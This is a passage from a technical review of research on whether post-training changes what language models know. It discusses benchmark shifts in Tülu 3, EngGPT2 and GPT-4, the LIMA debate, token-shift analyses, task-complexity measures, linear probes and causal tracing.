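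|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 65.9 → 68.7 → 68.2 | 29.3 → 29.3 → 29.1 | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 78.9 → 83.3 → 83.1 | 48.6 → 46.3 → 46.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 84.4 → 86.6 → 87.0 | 55.7 → 55.4 → 55.5 | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 |

In the 8B model, preference tuning raised the MMLU score and left the PopQA score flat, the reverse of what happened in Olmo 3 Think 7B. The tests also differed, as Lambert and colleagues put 15 solved examples in the PopQA prompt for the two smaller models and three for the largest. These examples show the model the expected form of the answer, so preference tuning has less to improve. This fits the view that Olmo's PopQA gains came partly from the form of its replies.

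The apparent effect of preference tuning on MMLU also depends on the prompt. Lambert and colleagues tested the 8B model with four prompts before and after that stage:

| Prompt | After instruction tuning | After preference tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples, no written reasoning | 62.1% | 64.4% | +2.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, first wording | 62.5% | 57.8% | −4.7 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, second wording | 65.2% | 67.4% | +2.2 |
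| Concise summary of the reasoning | 65.6% | 68.8% | +3.2 |

Preference tuning seems to have done substantial harm with one wording and to have helped with the other three. The model also gained 2.3 points without written reasoning, so better reasoning cannot explain the whole improvement. The model may have become better at handling lettered options or at using what it knew.

Reinforcement learning changed the MMLU scores of three Tülu models by only −0.5, −0.2 and +0.4 points. The training used mathematics problems and instructions for which a program could check the responses, so there was little reason to expect the models to gain new exam knowledge. If a tenth of the 8B model's answers switched between right and wrong, its 0.5-point drop could be due to chance.

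The 70B model's flat score is even less surprising, because this stage barely changed the model. Lambert and colleagues tracked the KL divergence, a measure of how far a model's output probabilities have moved from their starting point, and it stayed well below 1 throughout. Because the training was so light, the flat score is weak evidence about what heavier training would do.

### EngGPT2

*EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes a model released that year by the Italian technology company Engineering Group. The model's score on MMLU-Pro, the ten-option version of MMLU, stayed flat after instruction tuning but rose sharply after preference tuning. The paper also reports scores on MMLU-Redux, a rechecked version of MMLU, and AIME, a mathematics competition.

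| Stage | MMLU-Pro | MMLU-Redux | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 50.4% | 66.8% | 47% |
| After instruction tuning | 50.7% | 73.2% | 53% |
| After preference tuning | 57.3% | 75.5% | 70% |

Instruction tuning changed the MMLU-Pro score by 0.3 points and raised the MMLU-Redux score by 6.4 points. Ciarfaglia and colleagues describe both effects as marginal, which is accurate only for MMLU-Pro. The instruction data included questions from MMLU's training set, formatted like MMLU-Pro questions. Training on these questions could have contributed to the MMLU-Redux gain, but it makes the flat MMLU-Pro score harder to explain.

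EngGPT2's preference pairs came from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, as did Olmo 3 Think's. Preference training raised EngGPT2's MMLU-Pro score by 6.6 points but left Olmo 3 Think's MMLU score unchanged. The tests differ, and MMLU-Pro demands more reasoning. EngGPT2's AIME score also jumped at this stage, which suggests that the model became better at reasoning, although AIME has so few problems that the jump amounts to about five more correct answers. The stage scores don't include a test of recall or a measure of judged helpfulness, so they can't show whether either changed.

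### How developers choose checkpoints

Developers use benchmark scores to decide which version of a model to keep, so published scores are a biased sample of training's effects. Ettinger and colleagues tried several learning rates for instruction tuning, and several learning rates and dataset sizes for preference tuning. They used their benchmark suite, which includes MMLU, PopQA and AlpacaEval, to find the best candidates, then talked to the models informally before making a final choice. Ciarfaglia and colleagues tested many ways of merging 16 checkpoints with the instruction-tuned model and kept the one that did slightly better.

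Picking the best of several noisy scores exaggerates the result. If a developer tests five equally good checkpoints once each and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 1.2 standard deviations too high on average. Given the run-to-run variation measured for Olmo 3, that would be about 0.3 points on MMLU and 1.7 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Choosing the checkpoint by its average score across many tests reduces the excess on each test. Selection can also favour unchanged scores, as it may have in the earlier sycophancy experiments that chose training settings partly by MMLU accuracy.

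To guard against selection effects, Lambert and colleagues set aside some tests and did not look at them during development. On one of these, GPQA, the 8B model scored 31.9%, 31.2% and 35.7% after the three stages. Its MMLU score had followed the opposite pattern, rising in the second stage and slipping in the third. But GPQA has only a few hundred questions, and the standard error of each score is more than two points.

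Each stage also differs from the last in its data, training method and amount of training, so these comparisons cannot isolate the cause of a change in score. Some comparisons use single runs. Seven of the eight models here come from one institute, whose teams share data and methods.

The Olmo and Tülu tables also start after instruction tuning, so they don't show how scores changed from base model to assistant. The base version of Olmo 3 7B scored 66.9% on MMLU, but the team tested base models on multiple-choice tasks without the long written replies it used for assistants. The eight-point rise to 74.9% therefore reflects changes in both the model and the test. The base model had also already been trained on instruction data and written reasoning late in its pretraining.

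### GPT-4 and calibration

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the base model's average score on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams as 73.7%, and the average after post-training with RLHF as 74.0%. Scores rose on some exams and fell on others. OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially changed the model's abilities, but the comparison left out free-response questions, where a base model would be at a disadvantage because it has difficulty following instructions.

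Post-training did make GPT-4's calibration worse. A model is well calibrated if the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% turn out to be right 70% of the time. Researchers often sort answers into groups by probability and calculate the expected calibration error:

calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵦ ÷ *n*) × |accuracyᵦ − average probabilityᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in group *b*, and *n* is the total. On a subset of MMLU, GPT-4's calibration error rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it, so the average gap between probability and accuracy grew from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points.

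A model's calibration can get worse without any change in its score. In the earlier four-letter example, stretching the gaps between log-probabilities raised option B's share from 44% to 52%. If B is right on 44% of such questions, the model was perfectly calibrated before the change and is overconfident by eight points after it.

Other work suggests that much of this damage is reversible. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had already found that an RLHF model looked poorly calibrated, but that a single adjustment to its sampling temperature largely fixed this. The adjustment divides all the log-probabilities by the same number, which reverses any uniform stretching of them.

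In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked assistants, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, to state their confidence in their replies. The stated figures were usually better calibrated than the models' token probabilities, often cutting the calibration error by about half. The assistants evidently still had useful information about which answers were doubtful, even though their token probabilities had become a poorer guide to which ones.

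## Evidence from inside the model on what tuning changes

Benchmark scores and helpfulness ratings depend on a model's output, so neither can show whether a model with an unchanged score has kept its knowledge. Researchers have therefore compared base and tuned models token by token and examined their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. Much of this work began as a test of the superficial alignment hypothesis.

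### LIMA's 1,000 examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) hypothesized in *LIMA* that post-training mainly teaches format. If so, they reasoned, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a strong base model into a good assistant.

They tested this by training LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples, without preference tuning. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for creative writing, wrote 200 themselves and drew the last 50 from a collection of language tasks. The requests varied widely, but the replies shared the style of a helpful assistant.

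Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 requests with those of other assistants. They judged LIMA's answers equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's Davinci-003. LIMA also did better than a copy of the same base model trained on 52,000 Alpaca examples.

The training set had about 750,000 tokens, too little text to teach a model most of what it needs for such varied requests, so the base model must already have had much of that knowledge. But the crowd workers judged which answer was better, so the result does not show whether any facts became easier or harder for the model to recall.

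The forum post *MetaAI: less is less for alignment* called the LIMA paper "straightforwardly misleading". The post's author found the paper's hypothesis vague but argued that its prediction about small example sets was false. The author also objected that the paper reported no standard benchmark scores. Without those scores, readers could not tell from LIMA's high ratings how the model's abilities had changed.

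### Which tokens change

Most of the words in a tuned model's reply are ones its base model would also have chosen at that point. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 requests in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. For each token in a reply, they gave the base model the request and the reply up to that point, then checked how it ranked the token the chat model chose.

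The base model ranked the tuned model's token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and the openings of safety warnings. In a reply about the Chihuahua, the base model's first choices included the name of the breed and most of the details about its size. Two other pairs of 7-billion-parameter models gave similar results.

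The differences were largest at the start of a reply and shrank as it went on. This helps explain why first-token scoring works so poorly for tuned models, since it scores the answer at the point where tuning has changed the probabilities most.

A weakness of the method is that the base model is given everything the chat model has written so far, which may lead it towards an answer it would not have produced alone. A small share of tokens can also matter a great deal. In a 300-token reply, 7.8% is about 23 tokens, and changing a date or adding "not" would take only one.

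Lin and colleagues also improved base models' responses without any training, using a prompt with general instructions and three example answers in the style of an assistant. With this prompt, some base models matched or exceeded the ratings of their developers' own tuned versions, so the base models must already have been able to produce most of the content.

Tuning can work even without requests in the training data. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) trained models only on the replies from instruction datasets. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B with a version of the Alpaca data.

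| Training | Human rating of replies | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% unacceptable | 63.4% |
| Replies only | 91% excellent | 56.9% |
| Requests and replies | 97% excellent | 59.8% |

After ordinary instruction tuning, a model that had given almost no usable replies produced almost no poor ones, though its MMLU score fell by 3.6 points. Training on replies alone, without the requests they answered, improved the ratings nearly as much. The model had evidently learned to answer requests during pretraining. The lower MMLU scores may reflect some forgetting or a poorer fit with the test format, but the experiment does not separate the two.

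### Gains that a change of style cannot explain

The clearest evidence against the view that tuning changes only style comes from mathematics. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and other copies on 1,000 examples of a specific task. They then had GPT-4o compare the copies' answers using the judging prompt from the LIMA study.

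| Test | Accuracy, LIMA data | Accuracy, task data | Judge prefers LIMA model | Judge prefers task model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K mathematics problems | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Questions that combine two facts | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

In mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model trained on LIMA's examples, even though it was wrong 85% of the time. A researcher who relied on win rates would have concluded that those examples were the better training data.

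Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the number of training examples. Accuracy roughly followed a power law:

accuracy ∝ *D*^(1/*b*)

Here *D* is the number of examples and *b* is a constant for each model and task. If *b* were 4, a model would need 16 times as many examples to double its accuracy. The law can hold only over a limited range, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

Formatting errors mostly disappeared within the first 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as more examples were added. The prediction that a few examples are enough therefore holds for format but not for mathematical reasoning. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also concludes that reasoning may be less superficial than the research on token shifts suggested.

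These gains are weak evidence about what facts a model has stored, because a model can become much better at working through a problem without learning anything that would help it recall a fact such as the origin of the hyoid bone.

### Task complexity

Part of the dispute comes from the loose wording of the hypothesis, with no definition of "knowledge" or standard for how good the tuned model has to be. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces these terms with a measure of information.

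They define the complexity of a task *T* at a performance level *δ* as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches that level:

C(*T*, *δ*) = length of the shortest program that scores at least *δ* on *T*

The conditional version gives the program free access to a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. If *θ* stands for those weights:

C(*T*, *δ* | *θ*) = length of the shortest program that scores at least *δ* on *T* when it can use *θ*

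The difference between the two lengths is the amount of information the model contains about the task. A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems from scratch would have to be very long, since it must handle ordinary language as well as arithmetic. With a good base model, it might need only a short prompt. Under this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that access to a pretrained model lets short programs do many complex tasks.

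No method can calculate the shortest program exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short ones that worked. Each contained a compressed prompt, compressed training examples, or a small set of extra weights to add to the model. They counted this material toward the program's length, but not standard software libraries.

On GSM8K, the three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B's accuracy to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much larger programs brought little further improvement.

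The new definition answers part of the critics' case because it sets a performance target. Raghavendra and colleagues found that a few examples do not bring a model to its best performance, and the definition allows for this, since a task may need little information to reach 70% and far more to reach 90%.

The team also compared models before and after post-training. The base version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best GSM8K score. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference to the score. Post-training apparently made the model's ability much easier to reach, but it also raised the best score from 58.4% to 82.8%. The post-training data included GSM8K's own training problems, which could partly explain both changes.

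A short program can still encode more than superficial changes. A list of the correct letters for all 14,042 MMLU questions would take up about 3.5 kilobytes, at two bits per question, so the 151-kilobyte program has room for more than 40 such lists. Program length therefore limits how much a model could have learned from an adaptation, but it does not show whether the adaptation contained style, methods or facts. The main experiments covered mathematics, translation and instruction following, none of which tests factual recall.

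### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. At each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, *h*. The probe multiplies each number by a weight of its own, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(statement is true) = logistic(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *c*)

Researchers fit the weights *w* and the constant *c* on labelled examples, then test the probe on new ones. If the probe classifies the new examples well, the activations contain the information in a simple form. The model may not use that information when it answers, so it is useful to compare the probe's accuracy with the model's own.

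In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) made this comparison for six base models and their post-trained versions, each with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The first task was to judge whether a German text came from a person or an AI. The texts were short chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries.

Laubrock measured how well the models' answers separated the two kinds of text with a statistic called *d′*:

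*d′* = √2 × z(AUC)

AUC is the chance that the model's preference for the answer "AI" is stronger for a randomly chosen AI text than for a randomly chosen human text. The function z converts that chance into standard deviations on a normal curve. A *d′* of 0 means the model cannot tell AI texts from human texts, and a *d′* of 1 corresponds to an AUC of about 76%. A negative value means the preference for "AI" tends to be stronger for human texts.

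Probes separated the texts well, with a median *d′* of 1.35 for chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' own answers were mostly close to chance, and many were below it. Post-training lowered the *d′* of the answers by 0.34 on average, which would lower a model's AUC from 50% to about 40%.

With the original prompt, the decline appeared in 14 of 18 comparisons, but only 8 of the 18 showed it with all three prompts that Laubrock tried. The average over the three prompts was −0.29.

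Much of this change would not have shown up in an ordinary accuracy score. In 23 of 36 tests with the plain prompt, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. Its preference for "AI" could vary in strength from text to text without changing its answer, as can also happen on MMLU.

### Negated statements and known facts

On a second task, post-training had the opposite effect. Laubrock asked the models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Several base models answered badly, even though probes could detect the truth from their activations almost perfectly. The table gives *d′* (maximum 4.54) before and after post-training for these statements and for plain statements about a wide range of facts.

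| Model | Negated, probe | Negated, answers | Varied facts, probe | Varied facts, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 → 4.54 | 0.80 → 3.10 | 2.15 → 2.05 | 1.79 → 1.84 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 → 4.54 | −0.88 → 4.54 | 1.95 → 2.09 | 1.41 → 1.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 → 4.34 | 0.06 → 3.46 | 1.82 → 1.93 | 0.81 → 1.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 → 4.54 | 1.97 → 4.54 | 2.24 → 2.26 | 1.64 → 1.97 |
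| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 → 4.54 | 4.54 → 4.54 | 2.28 → 2.15 | 1.94 → 1.77 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 → 4.31 | 4.54 → 3.80 | 1.89 → 1.64 | 1.61 → 1.34 |

The two Gemma base models gave little probability to "True" or "False", so their starting values are less reliable.

Post-training fixed the answers of four models that had misread negation. Instruction tuning alone was enough for OLMo 2 and Apertus. Before tuning, these two models seem to have ignored the word "not" and judged only whether the city and the country matched. Some exam questions ask which option is *not* true, so this kind of fix could raise a multiple-choice score without teaching the model any new facts.

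The statements about varied facts are closer to a knowledge test. Averaged over the six models, the probes' *d′* hardly changed, from 2.06 to 2.02, while the answers' *d′* rose from 1.53 to 1.68. Most base models already used nearly all the information the probes could find, so there was little room for tuning to improve their answers. This fits the view that factual knowledge stays largely intact, although OLMo 3 is an exception because both measures fell.

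None of these tasks requires a model to produce a stored fact. Judging authorship depends on the wording of the text in the prompt, and a simple count of its words separated the classes about as well as the probes did. Judging a statement takes stored knowledge, but the prompt contains the claim, so the model only has to recognise it. The results are therefore more relevant to MMLU than to a recall test such as PopQA.

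Laubrock also found that the training data could shift the answers in either direction. The instruction data for OLMo 2 contained 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but a search found no requests to judge whether a text came from an AI. Laubrock then trained copies of the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, and for some copies added about 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgements of news articles.

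With the extra judgements, *d′* rose from −0.06 to 2.18 on the newspaper segments. On the chat messages, it fell from 0.04 to −0.58, because the features that mark AI-written news did not mark AI-written chat in the same way. Probes could still identify who wrote both kinds of text about as well as before, so a small amount of training had changed how the model used information it already had.

### Which layers change

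If tuning is superficial, we might expect it to affect only the last layers, just before the model chooses a word. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found some support for this in OLMo 2 32B. The similarity between the base and instruction-tuned versions' activations stayed above 0.98 through most of the network, then fell to about 0.94 in the final layer, on a scale where 1 means the same arrangement.

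Laubrock's experiments point to earlier layers. In one, Laubrock joined the first 8 layers of the instruction-tuned Apertus to the remaining 24 layers of its base model. On the textbook summaries, *d′* was 0.43 for the base model, −0.04 for the tuned model and −0.50 for the combination. Because the combination scored below both models, joining the two networks probably caused part of the drop.

Both findings can be right. Zhao and colleagues measured how far the activations had moved, whereas Laubrock tested which weights could change an answer. A small change in an early layer can grow as it passes through later layers.

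### Where models store facts

The best evidence here on stored facts comes from *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025). It uses causal tracing to find where a model holds the information it needs to judge a simple statement.

The method uses pairs of true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". The researchers run the model on the true statement and save its activations. They then run it on the false statement, but replace the activation at one layer and one token with the saved one. If this moves the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", that position carries relevant knowledge. Repeating this for every layer and token produces a map of the positions that carry it.

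The maps for base and post-trained models were almost identical. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between the base model's map and that of Meta's finished assistant was between 0.98 and 1.00 on seven sets of statements. A version with only instruction tuning gave similar figures. One of the seven sets consisted of facts taken from the tuning data, so the result also held for facts the model was tuned on.

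A matching map shows that the location is the same, but a model could store a corrected or damaged fact in the same place as the old one. Du and colleagues also averaged each map over many statements and set the weaker half of its range to zero, which would hide changes to individual facts. The maps therefore make a large reorganisation of knowledge unlikely, but they cannot exclude small gains and losses that cancel out in a benchmark score.

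The team then copied activations from one version of a model to the other. Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but those from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. Post-training had evidently kept the base model's way of representing facts and added new ones. The new representations could hold new knowledge or only encode the old knowledge differently.

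A model's internal representation of truth also persisted after post-training. Du and colleagues trained probes on the activations of a Meta base model, then used them to classify statements as true or false from the activations of the assistant built on it. Across six test sets, these probes were within four percentage points of the accuracy of probes trained on the assistant itself, and were sometimes more accurate.

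Researchers can often make a model refuse a harmless request by adding a particular pattern to its activations. The assistant's own pattern produced refusals for all the harmless requests tested, but the base model's pattern did so for only 8% of them. Post-training had changed how the model refuses requests far more than how it distinguishes true from false. The second explanation of a flat score, that knowledge stays intact but the model uses it differently, predicts this result.

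### Attempts to add facts by tuning

Whether instruction tuning adds knowledge may depend on how much of the model it changes. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru et al., 2024) compared full tuning, which adjusts all the weights, with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals fixed.

Models tuned with LoRA mostly chose the same tokens as their base models, except near the start of each sentence. Training on 52 or 326 times as many examples did not noticeably improve GPT-4's ratings of their answers, including those for factuality. These results, like the 2023 imitation experiments, suggest that ordinary instruction data adds little knowledge.

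Full tuning changed far more of the tokens, but the answers became less factual. A model tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples received better factuality ratings than one fully tuned on 326,000. It also did better on medical questions than a model fully tuned on 52,000 medical examples.

Ghosh and colleagues attribute many of the errors to models imitating their training data. A model trained on long, detailed answers may start correctly, run out of knowledge and then invent the rest. In their examples, training on simplified answers prevented some of these inventions. A learned style can thus cause factual errors even if the model has forgotten nothing, and training models to be warm seemed to have the same effect.

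Ghosh and colleagues also report that about 81% of the words at the most changed positions appeared somewhere in the tuning data. This is weaker evidence of copying than it seems, because most common words would appear somewhere in 52,000 examples anyway. The harm from full tuning may also depend on the learning rate. They used the same rate for both methods, five times the initial rate that Zhou and colleagues chose for LIMA.

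Tuning can add facts when the training data states them directly. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ends. For each event they wrote a direct question, such as which artist had Spotify's most streamed song of 2023, and a two-step question, such as who that artist's father is. They trained two versions of the model on the events, the base model and a copy already trained in two-step reasoning on older facts.

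| Model | Direct questions, before → after | Two-step questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8% → 65% | 12% → 37% |
| Model with reasoning practice | 32% → 81% | 27% → 55% |

The direct questions were also the training prompts, so the "after" scores may show only that the models memorised the replies. The two-step questions were new, so scores on them are better evidence that the models could use what they had learned.

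On the two-step questions, the model with reasoning practice gained 28 points from training on the event and the base model gained 25, a negligible difference with only 100 questions. The practised model's higher final score mainly reflects its higher starting score. These gains give little support to Raghavendra and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning practice helps a model absorb new facts. The practised model did benefit more when the researchers put the event in the prompt instead of training on it, scoring 71% on two-step questions against 34% for the base model.

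MMLU would not register this kind of learning, because its questions date from 2020.

Raghavendra and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Gekhman and colleagues, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, as evidence that tuning a model on unfamiliar facts can lead it to invent others. They saw something similar in their own base model, which often made up details of the events even after training on them. Reasoning practice reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

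### Facts that a model holds but does not produce

A model's recall score can rise after tuning without the model learning new facts. In the news experiment, reasoning practice raised the score on direct questions from 8% to 32% before the model had seen any of the events. The practice data contained nothing from after March 2023, so the gain must have come from better guesses or better use of what the model had already learned.

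Other research suggests that models encode more information than their answers show. Laubrock cites work by Orgad and colleagues (2025) in which probes were better than a model's own responses at detecting whether its answer was correct. A wrong answer from a base model is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

To show that tuning added a fact, researchers would need one that could not have been in the base model's training data, such as a recent event or an invented biography. They could then ask the tuned model about it in several new forms and compare its answers with those of a copy that had the same training in style and format but without the fact.
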